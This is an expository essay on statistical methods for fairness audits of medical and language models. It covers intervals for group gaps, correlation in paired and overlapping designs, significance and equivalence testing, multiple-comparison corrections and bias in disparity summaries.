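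Wang's direct calculation for the same counts gives −0.26 to 0.06. This interval is symmetric around −0.10 because it extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, while the rebuilt interval is lopsided because group A's Wilson interval is. Neither rules out equal rates or a 20-point gap, so an expert would draw the same conclusion from both. The rebuilt interval is arguably better, because Wang gives the symmetric formula only as an illustration and calls it shaky for small groups, and *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide to statistical software, advises against it.

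The method extends beyond differences between rates. *Interval Estimation for a Difference Between Intraclass Kappa Statistics* (Donner and Zou, 2002) builds on the same idea to compare kappas, which measure how far two raters agree beyond chance. A reader could also apply the formula to AUROCs, since each comes with an estimate and two limits, as long as the separate intervals are good. A package on CRAN, the public archive for the statistics language R, computes these intervals for ratios as well as differences.

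When two groups have no patients in common, readers can still calculate an interval for the gap from the separate intervals in the 2023 format. To do so, they must know the square-and-add method and apply it to every pair they want to compare. Petersen and colleagues want to give experts as much information as possible, but an expert who has never heard of the method doesn't get the information about the gap.

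### The same prompts for both groups

The reply fails when the two groups' results are not independent. This is common in audits of language models, where the auditor writes one job application, gives it to the model once with a name typical of one group and once with a name typical of another, and changes nothing else. Some applications are strong and will succeed under either name. If the sample happens to include many strong ones, both groups' rates will be too high together, and the error mostly cancels when the auditor subtracts them. With ρ for the correlation between the two estimates, the formula becomes

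$$SE_{gap} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

The last term is twice the covariance, which measures how far the two estimates move together. A table of separate intervals doesn't contain it. Suppose both groups have a standard error of 0.03, so each interval extends 0.059 on either side:

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval if the observed gap is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
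| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.042 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.060 | −0.07 to 0.17 |

The per-group report is the same in all four cases. A reader who rebuilds the gap interval by square-and-add always gets the third row, which is more than three times too wide if the correlation is 0.9. The last row could arise if the model had to pick exactly one of two candidates each time, since every selection in one group would then be a rejection in the other. In that case the rebuilt interval would be too narrow, so a reader can't assume that it is conservative.

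Cumming says that researchers cannot use separate intervals to assess a difference between correlated means. Many don't realize this, according to *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005).

The missing term can matter a lot, as it does in a recent hiring audit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 language models whether to call back job candidates. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, made the same decision for both candidates in 94% of pairs. It called back only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with an interval of 1.82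 to 2.43.

A reader who has only the two callback rates would get a much wider interval. If the model called back about half of all candidates, treating the groups as independent would give an interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.0 points. That still excludes zero, but an interval this wide would include zero if the gap were smaller. The newer models in the study either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-coded names. GPT-4o-mini favoured them by 0.61 points, significant at the 1% level. If its callback rate was anywhere between about 14% and 86%, an interval rebuilt from the separate rates would include zero, and the reader would miss a preference that the paired data show clearly.

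The loss can be even greater when the outcome is an amount of money. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 résumés into twelve versions that differed in cues to gender and ethnicity, and asked models to estimate a salary. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a regular recruiter, estimated $899 more for the male version on average. The résumés come from 24 occupational categories, including teaching, finance and engineering, so salaries vary a lot for reasons unrelated to gender. If the standard deviation between résumés were $30,000, each group's average would have a standard error of about $600, and a reader who treated the groups as independent would calculate an interval for the gap of roughly −$770 to $2,570. Comparing versions of the same résumé removes the differences between occupations. Keita and colleagues found a higher average for male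 versions in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role that they tested.

Fixing this takes only a few more numbers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses the same problem when comparing two models on the same questions, and suggests reporting the correlation alongside the difference and its interval. For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can instead report four counts of pairs, those where both candidates succeed, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, extends square-and-add to paired data by adding a correlation term calculated from these counts. One example has 50 pairs, with counts of 20, 12, 2 and 16. The rates are 0.64 and 0.44, and the paired interval for the gap is 0.06 to 0.32. Without the correlation term, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.37.

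Newcombe also checked the coverage of ten methods at 9,100 settings with between 10 and 100 pairs. The usual textbook formula for paired rates had an average coverage of only 85%, and in the worst case its interval almost never contained the true gap. Square-and-add with the correlation term averaged 95% but fell to 64% at some settings. A small correction to the correlation raised the minimum to 90%. Printing the four counts is therefore safer than printing only an interval, because readers can then recompute the interval with a better method if the original one was poor.

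Some metrics, such as AUROC, have no value for a single case, so the auditor cannot compute a difference for each pair. The auditor can use the bootstrap instead, provided that each resample keeps the pairs together. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on testing language models with altered prompts, draws cases with replacement 1,000 times, each time using the same draw for both conditions and recording the difference between them. Petersen and colleagues resample each group separately, which is fine for groups of different patients but would lose the correlation within pairs in a paired audit.

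### Groups that share members

Overlapping groups cause the same problem even without pairing. Petersen and colleagues explicitly allow groups to overlap, and they build the 41 groups in their smaller case study from combinations of sex, age, origin and province. Such a list can include both women and young women, so that every young woman in the test data counts towards both rates.

Suppose an audit covers 500 women, of whom 250 are over 65, and the rates for the older women and for all women are both close to 0.40. The standard error is 0.031 for the older women and 0.022 for all women. The formula for independent groups gives a standard error of 0.038 for the gap between the two rates. But the older women make up half of the full group, so part of the error cancels. When the rates are similar, the correct formula subtracts the squared standard errors instead of adding them, which gives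 √(0.031² − 0.022²), or 0.022. An interval for the gap rebuilt from the two separate intervals with the independent-groups formula would therefore be about 73% too wide.

When neither group contains the other, and the rates are again similar, the correlation is the number of shared members divided by the square root of the product of the group sizes. For 400 women and 400 people over 65 with 200 members in common, it is 0.5. A reader can correct for this only if the auditor reports the number of shared members, which a list of groups and their sizes doesn't include. It's usually simpler to avoid the overlap by comparing older women with the other women.

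Another option is to calculate all the gaps together from the full dataset. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this for COMPAS, a tool that predicts recidivism. It compares the tool's precision for white defendants with its precision for every subgroup formed from race, sex and age. Subgroups defined only by sex and age include some of the same white defendants. The method gives an interval for each gap and aims for a 90% chance that all the intervals contain the true values at once, which readers could not reconstruct from one interval per group.

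### Repeated templates

Language-model audits also tend to reuse a few prompt templates many times. In Wang's example, an audit repeats each of 10 templates 100 times with different names or places, which produces 1,000 rows. These rows aren't independent, because prompts from one template tend to get similar answers. If the correlation between two answers from the same template is 0.1, the standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of rows by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 1,000 rows provide about as much evidence as 92 independent ones. An interval calculated as if all the rows were independent will be far too narrow.

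Wang recommends either averaging within each template first or using a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, and in both cases reporting the number of templates. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses this kind of bootstrap, with each combination of an occupation and a source photo as one unit. It also removes one unit at a time to check that no result depends on a single photo.

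This fixes the per-group intervals, but it can make them less useful for judging the gap. Suppose some templates describe a strict employer and others a lenient one. The selection rate then varies a lot between templates, and with only ten templates, each group's corrected interval is wide. But if strict templates lower both groups' rates equally, the gap is about the same in every template, and its interval can stay narrow. An auditor who follows the 2023 format and handles the templates correctly would then publish two wide, overlapping intervals, even though the data are enough to estimate the gap precisely.

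How much clustering affects the interval for the gap varies between audits. Gao and colleagues used four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 job postings, and resampled whole postings to get their intervals. For GPT-3.5-turbo, calculating the interval from the pair counts alone, ignoring the postings, gives the same result to two decimals. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) had models rank bundles of applications. Allowing for the bundles changed interval widths by between −87% and +114%, though it didn't change any conclusions. A reader can't predict the size or even the direction of such a correction from a table of group rates, so the auditor has to make it.

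### Comparing a model before and after an update

An auditor who checks whether an update made a model fairer has to compare both groups, which may be independent, and model versions, which score the same people. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study the change in the absolute gap, which is the new model's absolute gap minus the old one's. For each group and outcome, they count the people who get a positive prediction from both versions, only the old one, only the new one, or neither. The people on whom the versions disagree are enough to calculate how much a group's rate changed. The absolute gaps also depend on the rates themselves, so the auditor has to keep the cases where the versions agree.

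Their simulations show that an interval computed directly for the gap can still be unreliable. In one setting with 2,000 simulated audits, nominal 95% intervals from a common version of the bootstrap contained the true change 92% of the time. Another common version, applied to the same data, gave intervals of exactly the same width, but they contained the true change only 85% of the time. The second version also led to firm conclusions more often, with 376 correct and 43 wrong, compared with 78 correct and 3 wrong for the first. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that the update had reduced the gap when it had not.

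Ceross and Zhu want auditors to justify their choice of interval and state a decision margin. They also ask auditors to report each group's rates, so that levelling down isn't mistaken for an improvement.

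## The objections to p-value tests, and the case for testing

Petersen and colleagues' second premise is that significance tests only appear to settle whether a model treats groups alike. They rely for this argument on Greenland and colleagues, whose guide to common misreadings accompanied a 2016 statement on p-values by the American Statistical Association (ASA). The statement was the association's first position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) recount in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that the experts who drafted the statement disagreed intensely about parts of it.

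Both texts harshly criticize how researchers use p-values, but neither recommends abandoning them. The ASA's third principle is that nobody should base a decision *only* on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Greenland and colleagues write that comparing groups "requires statistics that directly test and estimate the differences across groups". The 2023 format omits both the test and the estimate, so the source Petersen and colleagues cite supports their distrust of verdicts but not their remedy. Several of the objections still matter for audits.

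### Small audits are easier to pass

In the hospital example, the observed gap is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 8.0 points, so a test for a zero gap gives a p-value of about 0.21. An auditor would call this "not significant", and many readers would infer that the model treats the groups alike. A dispute over a test of police facial recognition concerns the same inference.

Greenland and colleagues call this inference false, because the same data may fit other hypotheses as well or better. In the hospital example, the observed gap of 10 points lies halfway between 0 and 20, so a test of the hypothesis that the true gap is 20 points also gives a p-value of 0.21. Anyone who concludes from the first test that the model is fair could conclude from the second, by the same reasoning, that it selects group A half as often as group B.

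If the true rates in two groups were 0.30 and 0.40, about three quarters of audits with 40 patients in one group and 200 in the other would find no significant difference. With five times as many patients in each group, only about a fifth would. A developer that wants a clean result therefore has a reason to test few people from the minority group. Greenland and colleagues expect p-values above 0.05 to be over-reported when the funder has a stake in finding no effect, and they cite studies that observed this. A developer that pays for its own audit has the same stake, though they were not writing about AI.

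Repeating small audits doesn't help if readers judge each one separately. In an example from the same guide, five studies each have a p-value of 0.10, so none is significant, but combining them gives a p-value of 0.01. Group size also distorts comparisons within one audit. If the model selected 120 of 400 patients in another group at the hospital, that group's rate would be 0.30, the same as group A's. But its gap from group B would have a p-value of 0.02, so the auditor would flag this group and not group A.

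A defender of testing can reply that the error comes from misreading the result. An auditor who prints the gap interval next to the p-value shows that the true gap could be anywhere from −26 to 6 points, and nobody should call that evidence of equality. Leaving out the test does not prevent the error, since a reader can draw the same false conclusion from two wide, overlapping intervals.

### Trivial gaps and the 0.05 cutoff

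Very large audits have the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a model selects 40.0% of one group and 40.5% of another, with 100,000 people in each, the half-point gap is significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. The ASA's fifth principle is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value in a large enough sample.

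Almost no model treats two groups exactly alike, so a test of exact equality mostly measures whether the auditor collected enough data to detect the gap. The interval for the gap, 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, shows how large the gap plausibly is, but it doesn't settle whether the gap is trivial. Half a point in a group of 100,000 is 500 people, and the domain expert may think 500 missed scans are too many.

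The theory of testing doesn't require the hypothesis to be zero effect, though. Greenland and colleagues blame statistics teaching for the habit of testing only that hypothesis, and point out that researchers can also test whether an effect is no greater than some chosen amount. The objection applies to the default hypothesis, and an auditor with a decision margin can test a better one.

The cutoff is also arbitrary. If the model had selected 10 of the 40 patients in group A, the p-value would be 0.051 and the model would pass. Selecting one fewer would lower the p-value to 0.019, and the model would fail. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* recommends reporting exact p-values and reading them as degrees of compatibility with the hypothesis. That advice suits research better than an audit, since a hospital must eventually decide whether to use the model. The ASA accepts that practical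 considerations often require yes-or-no decisions and asks only that people also consider other evidence. In a comment on Amstat News' *ASA Releases 'Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values'* (2016), Stuart Hurlbert, a longtime critic of how scientists use statistics, argued that research never needs such decisions but that they are fine in quality control. An audit before deployment seems closer to quality control than to research.

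### Many groups and many metrics

If a model has no gaps between groups, about one in twenty tests at the 5% level will raise a false alarm. Audits involve many tests. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines six attributes, including ethnic background and nationality, and gets 2,592 groups. One test per group would produce about 130 false alarms for a single metric. Comparing all 820 pairs in Petersen and colleagues' smaller case study would produce about 41.

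Statisticians have standard corrections for this, and Wang describes two goals for them. The first is to limit the chance of any false alarm. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. The Holm method gives the same guarantee but detects more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. The second goal is to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. For this, the Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is below its own limit, then flags it and every one before it.

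Suppose an audit makes five comparisons and aims for 5% in each case:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags one gap, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. With 100 people in each of two groups and rates near 0.40, a gap must be about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant in a single test. After a Bonferroni correction for 820 pairs, it must be about 27. An auditor could therefore hide a serious gap by adding hundreds of pointless comparisons. Wang suggests choosing a few primary comparisons before seeing the data, correcting for those, and treating the rest as exploratory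 until someone replicates them.

The format without tests has the same problem, but less visibly. Among 41 separate 95% intervals, about two will miss their true values, and a reader who scans the column for the most extreme groups is making many comparisons without counting them. The ASA's fourth principle applies here because it covers any case where someone chooses what to present based on the results, even without a formal test. Petersen and colleagues' graphs show calibration curves for the best and worst calibrated groups, but the intervals on those curves are not adjusted for that selection. Correcting for it requires knowing how many groups there were, and a reader working by eye has no method for doing so.

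### Reading an interval as a test

People can still read results as yes or no when intervals replace tests, because any 95% interval, such as the Wilson interval, can be used as a test at the 5% level. Greenland and colleagues prefer intervals because they draw attention to the whole range of plausible effects, but warn that 95% intervals force the 0.05 cutoff on readers and are "in this way" as bad as a verdict of significant or not significant.

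Fairness researchers use this link deliberately. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) measures how much worse a model performs after a small change that should not matter, and tests the result by checking whether a tolerance lies inside a one-sided interval. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, consider models with a coefficient for each sensitive attribute, such as sex. They suggest one can argue that a model is fair if the intervals for all these coefficients include zero. They caution that minor effects become significant in large samples, but they don't warn that with little enough data, every interval will include zero and every model will count as fair. This is the same mistake as treating a non-significant p-value as evidence of fairness.

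Researchers often treat confidence intervals as significance tests. Messam, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, sampled 985 articles published between 1997 and 2017 in a leading journal of veterinary epidemiology, and reviewed a subset in detail. They counted an interval as a stand-in for a test if the text called the estimate significant without giving a p-value, or remarked on whether the interval included the value for no effect. Of the discussion sections that included intervals, 61% used at least some of them this way, and most of the rest didn't interpret their intervals at all. The sample covers one journal and measures what authors wrote, but these authors were trained researchers, and the people who read fairness audits often won't be.

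Petersen and colleagues have a partial answer. The intervals in the veterinary journal were often for odds ratios, where a value of 1 means no effect, so a reader could test each one at a glance. A selection rate has no such value, so nobody can declare a model fair or unfair from an interval of 0.18 to 0.45 alone. But someone who has to decide about the model will compare two groups, usually by checking whether their intervals overlap. When the test result is left out, readers therefore use a stricter test without knowing it.

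### Testing against a margin

Defenders of testing can answer the objections about small audits and trivial gaps by changing the hypothesis they test. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least as large as the decision margin, in either direction. The developer passes only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims the model is fair.

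The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. Let *d* be the observed gap, *SE* its standard error and *δ* the margin. One test has to reject a true gap of −*δ* or lower, and the other has to reject a true gap of *δ* or higher. At the 5% level both succeed when

$$\frac{d + \delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\delta - d}{SE} > 1.645$$

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for the gap to lie between −*δ* and *δ*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

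With a margin of five percentage points, the hospital audit fails this test and the audit with 100,000 people per group passes, which reverses the verdicts of the test for a zero gap. An auditor can also ask whether the gap is clearly *above* the margin. That leaves three possible results, shown here with the ordinary 95% interval and gaps in percentage points:

| Selected in A and in B | Gap | p-value for a zero gap | 95% interval | Compared with the margin |
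|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40, 80 of 200 | −10 | 0.21 | −26 to 6 | Undecided |
| 60 of 200, 400 of 1,000 | −10 | 0.005 | −17 to −3 | Undecided |
| 600 of 2,000, 4,000 of 10,000 | −10 | below 0.001 | −12 to −8 | Too large |
| 40,000 of 100,000, 40,500 of 100,000 | −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Small enough |

The second row is significant but still undecided, because the true gap could be as small as three points. "Undecided" is the accurate result for the small audits, but a pass-or-fail test of a zero gap doesn't include that outcome.

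*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) applies a similar idea to the ratio of selection rates. The null hypothesis is that the ratio is at or below a fixed margin, so a model passes only if the data show that the ratio is higher. The test guards against a gap in only one direction, since a model that selects the first group three times as often as the second would pass easily.

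Reversing the burden of proof makes it hard for a model to pass when groups are small. If both groups have rates near 0.40 and the margin is five points, a model can't pass with fewer than about 520 people per group, even if the observed rates are identical. For the model to have an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are equal, the auditor needs about 1,650 people per group. With only 100 people from the minority group, the auditor can't rule out a gap of eight points, however many people they sample from the majority. Petersen and colleagues analyse groups as small as 100, so models would fail this kind of test on many of their groups just because the groups are small.

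That may be the right outcome for a cancer screening model and an unreasonable one for a model that sorts email. The expert also has to set the margin in advance, since anyone who picks it afterwards can choose one that the model meets. Equivalence testing therefore still requires the human judgement that Petersen and colleagues consider essential, and someone has to write that judgement down.

Himmelreich and colleagues reverse the burden of proof without measuring a gap. They require performance above a floor *c* in every group and compare two tests. Their "optimist" assumes that the model meets the floor until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" assumes that it does not. For a group of size *n* with observed accuracy *m*, the two tests use the upper and lower limits of the same interval:

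$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The hospital's model is correct for 31 of the 40 patients in group A, an accuracy of 0.775, so the confidence limits are 0.67 and 0.88. If the floor is 0.80, the optimist would pass the model even though its observed accuracy is below the floor. The pessimist would fail it even if the floor were 0.70.

Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's test could reward developers for collecting little data. To look for this effect, they trained models on growing shares of widely used fairness datasets, and found that the highest floor the optimist would accept tended to rise with more data. But they retrained the models each time, so the floor may have risen because the models got better. If the model and its observed accuracy stay the same, a larger test group always lowers the highest floor the optimist would accept, so a developer who has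 finished training still has an incentive to collect little test data.

The pessimist's test also has a technical flaw. It uses the Wald interval, which has zero width when every prediction is correct, so it would certify perfect accuracy for a group of one correctly classified person. A better interval would fix this. A more basic limit is that the test checks for a minimum accuracy in each group, not for equality between groups. A model with an accuracy of 0.99 for one group and 0.75 for another can meet a floor of 0.70 in both.

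### Permutation tests and control across groups

The p-values so far come from a formula that assumes fairly large groups, an assumption that a permutation test avoids. As Wang explains, if the model treats both groups alike, the group labels are interchangeable, so the auditor shuffles them many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. In the hospital example this happens in about 29% of shuffles, so the p-value is 0.29, compared with 0.21 from the formula. The conclusion is the same, but the difference shows that the second decimal means little with 40 patients.

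The auditor has to shuffle labels in a way that fits the structure of the data. If prompts share templates, Wang advises shuffling whole templates. If the groups differ in something else that affects the outcome, such as the time period, the auditor can limit the shuffling to cases from the same period.

Plain shuffling also tests more than most auditors want, because it treats the groups as interchangeable in every respect, including their base rates. If two groups have the same AUROC but different base rates, shuffling may misjudge how much the gap varies by chance and produce too many false alarms. The method DiCiccio and colleagues published in 2020 addresses this by dividing the gap by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle. It works for any metric whose variance the auditor can estimate, so a defender can test differences in calibration or AUROC, the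 properties Petersen and colleagues care about most.

For audits with many overlapping groups, a defender can use the simultaneous intervals that Cherian and Candès calculated for COMPAS, described earlier. These intervals remain valid even if an auditor picks out the worst group after seeing the results. Cherian and Candès also offer a way to flag groups whose gap exceeds a chosen tolerance while limiting the expected share of false alarms. Himmelreich and colleagues note that the intervals come from a bootstrap. Resampling the whole dataset preserves the overlap between groups, so the method can adjust for related comparisons and lose less precision than if it treated each one separately. Sutariya and Petersen call the approach rigorous but think it is less accessible to medical imaging practitioners because it is far from their standard workflows.

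### Groups too small for a verdict

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) choose the test according to the amount of data. They compare the selection rate in each group with the rate among everyone else, and count the people selected and rejected in each. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the standard formula. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. Their default prior is equivalent to adding one selected and one rejected person to each side of the comparison. They then draw many plausible pairs of rates, take the middle 95% of the gaps between them, and report a violation if that range excludes zero.

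The hospital selected only 12 patients from group A, so it would get the Bayesian version. The range is about −0.24 to 0.07, the same to two decimals as the interval a reader could rebuild from the separate Wilson intervals.

The more useful part of the paper is a calculation of when a test can find anything. If a model rejects half of all people, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections to count as disadvantaged. If it rejects 90%, a group with fewer than 35 members can't count as disadvantaged even if the model rejects all of them. In a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls this a "no-power zone". An auditor who marks such groups as untestable avoids the worst misreading of a non-significant result. The published algorithm doesn't mark them, and gives "no statistically significant violation" for untestable and well-tested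 groups alike.

Ferrara and colleagues go too far in presenting significance as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds on the size of the gap. Their definition would make the half-point gap between two groups of 100,000 a fairness violation, and the 5% level is also a convention. They have a better case against another way of handling small groups, which is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues show that, with a tolerance of 0.01, this method gives no protection to a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, because even the largest possible weighted gap stays below the limit.

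### Intervals and tests together in *meval*

Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox, *meval*, uses several of these methods alongside the per-group intervals that Petersen and colleagues recommended in 2023. The user supplies the model's predictions, the true outcomes and patient details, and sets a minimum group size and a limit on how many attributes to combine. The toolbox normally calculates AUROC intervals with a formula, but switches to another method for groups of 50 or fewer and for groups that the model ranks perfectly, because the formula gives very poor coverage there.

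The tests compare each group with a "complementary" group that differs on every attribute used to define it. The complement of women under 25 is everyone who is not female and is at least 25. Sutariya and Petersen chose this because testing all pairs would require correcting for so many comparisons that the tests could easily miss real differences. Picking the interesting pairs after seeing the results would be cherry-picking. For 41 groups, their method needs 41 tests per metric, while testing all pairs would need 820.

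This choice leaves young men and older women out of the comparison. If a model works badly for all young people, young women will differ from older men even though sex makes no difference. If it works badly for young people and equally badly for men, young women and older men each have one disadvantage, and the gap between them can vanish. The toolbox also tests groups defined by one attribute, which should reveal these patterns, but a reader who looks only at the row for young women could misunderstand the result.

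*meval* computes p-values with DiCiccio and colleagues' permutation test and applies the Holm correction. In the published graphs, one asterisk means a p-value of at most 0.01 and two mean at most 0.001, so "not significant" includes results between 0.01 and 0.05. The toolbox chooses which groups to display by combining their ranks on p-value and size of gap, which keeps tiny but significant gaps from dominating the display. The correction covers the p-values, but the separate intervals don't account for the toolbox having picked the most striking groups.

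Sutariya and Petersen tried significance testing on two datasets. In the first, they trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions in the ISIC 2020 image collection and tested it on a fifth of the images. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but they attribute this mainly to different base rates. A model with group A's true and false positive rates, 0.60 and 0.12, is right 78% of the time in group A, where 37.5% of patients have the disease. It would be right 85% of the time if only 10% had it, without being any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The significant differences in accuracy were therefore statistically correct but little evidence about fairness. They found no significant differences in AUROC, and the model was poorly calibrated overall. The AUROC result doesn't establish equality, because the study sets no equivalence margin, and readers need the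 confidence intervals to see how large a difference could remain.

The second dataset, MIMIC-CXR, contains chest X-rays. To avoid very small groups, Sutariya and Petersen built a test set of 1,757 images. For each of the five largest racial groups, they included 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels, or as many as they could find. They focused on the label "no finding", meaning the X-ray shows no disease. Specificity for this label is the share of patients with a finding whom the model does not label "no finding". Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, as an earlier study had found, but AUROC did not.

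They then compared the full curves for white and Black patients. The curves were similar, so the model seemed to rank patients about equally well in both groups, but the shared decision threshold put the groups at different points on the curves and gave them different error rates. The test showed that the specificity gap was unlikely to be noise, and the separate curves, of the kind that Petersen and colleagues asked for in 2023, showed that it came from the shared threshold.

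## Simulations of disparity statistics in small groups

Simulations can show whether a disparity statistic works, which a real audit can't do because nobody knows the true gap. Researchers choose the true rates, draw many random samples, and check how close the statistic comes to the true value.

### Absolute gaps and maxima

Suppose the hospital's model has a true selection rate of 40% in both groups. With 40 patients in group A and 200 in group B, the observed gap varies around zero with a standard error of 8.5 percentage points. The observed rate is higher in group A in some audits and in group B in others. Because each group's observed rate is unbiased, the signed gaps average out to zero over many audits, however small the groups are.

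The absolute gap is biased because gaps of −8 and +8 both count as 8 instead of canceling out. It averages about 6.8 points in this example, even though the model treats the groups alike.

Sampling error produces a larger gap between the best and worst groups when an auditor divides the same people into more groups. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and an auditor divides 5,000 people into ten equal groups, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 5.5 percentage points on average. With 100 equal groups, the average difference is about 28 points.

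In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six statistics that summarise how much a metric varies across groups: the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest group, the largest and the average distance from the mean, the variance, and an inequality index from economics. Popular fairness toolkits use several of these. Lum and colleagues split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and repeated each setting 1,000 times. All six statistics were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups, even if the true variation is the same.

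This is an objection to picking the two most extreme groups after seeing the results, not to reporting an interval for the signed gap between two groups that the auditor chose in advance.

### The variance across groups

For the variance, Lum and colleagues derived the exact size of the bias. Let *K* be the number of groups, *Y*ₖ the observed rate in group *k*, *μ*ₖ its true rate and *σ*ₖ the standard error of *Y*ₖ. Then

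$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

On average, the variance an auditor finds across groups equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, which is sampling noise. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 0.8 in every group, the true variance is zero, but the auditor will find a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. This is a standard deviation of almost six percentage points. If the group sizes range from 10 to 90 instead, the variance found rises to about 0.0044, because the small groups add more noise than the large ones remove.

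An auditor can correct the estimate by estimating the noise term and subtracting it, as statisticians in other fields have done since the 1950s. This makes the estimate right on average, but Lum and colleagues found that the correction fails when the auditor uses the bootstrap to get an interval. Each resample starts from the observed rates, which already contain sampling noise, and adds a second round of noise, so subtracting the noise once leaves about half of it. Their "double-corrected" version subtracts both rounds, using 2*Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n* − *Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n*² for each resampled rate *Y* in a group of size *n*.

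They tested all three versions on 5,000 people in 100 groups, again with 1,000 repetitions. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance:

| True accuracy | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in every group | 50 each | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 0.8 in every group | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 0.1 to 0.9 | 50 each | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
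| From 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

In the first two rows, an auditor using either of the simpler methods would have found "significant" unfairness every time in a model that was equally accurate for every group. The double-corrected intervals do much better. Their coverage is above 95% in these rows partly because Lum and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, so an interval can miss a true variance of zero only by being too high. The simulation covers two extremes, no variation between groups and accuracies from 10% to 90%. The study didn't measure coverage between these extremes, where most real models lie.

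Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult dataset, which has income records for 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and tested it on 30% of the records, which they divided into five groups by race and eight by age. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. For the true positive rate, the uncorrected intervals suggested clear variation by both race and age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero.

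The uncorrected variance is positive unless every group has exactly the same observed rate. Its interval will therefore almost always exclude zero, so excluding zero isn't evidence of unfairness. With groups this small, the corrected result doesn't show that the true positive rates are equal.

### Summary statistics and inspection by eye

Lum and colleagues also argue against judging fairness by looking at each group separately. They show bar charts of accuracy for three imaginary spam filters, broken down by the author's age and by language. It is hard to tell from the bars which filter varies least across age groups, or whether age or language matters more. A developer tuning a model may have hundreds or thousands of versions, too many to compare by eye. Lum and colleagues accept that inspection works for a few large groups, as in well-known audits of recidivism prediction and face analysis,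 but they want a corrected summary for many groups or many models.

This is convincing for choosing among many models, but less so for judging one model, because the bars have no intervals. The 2023 format would at least show readers which groups are too small to judge, though not how much of the spread across groups is noise.

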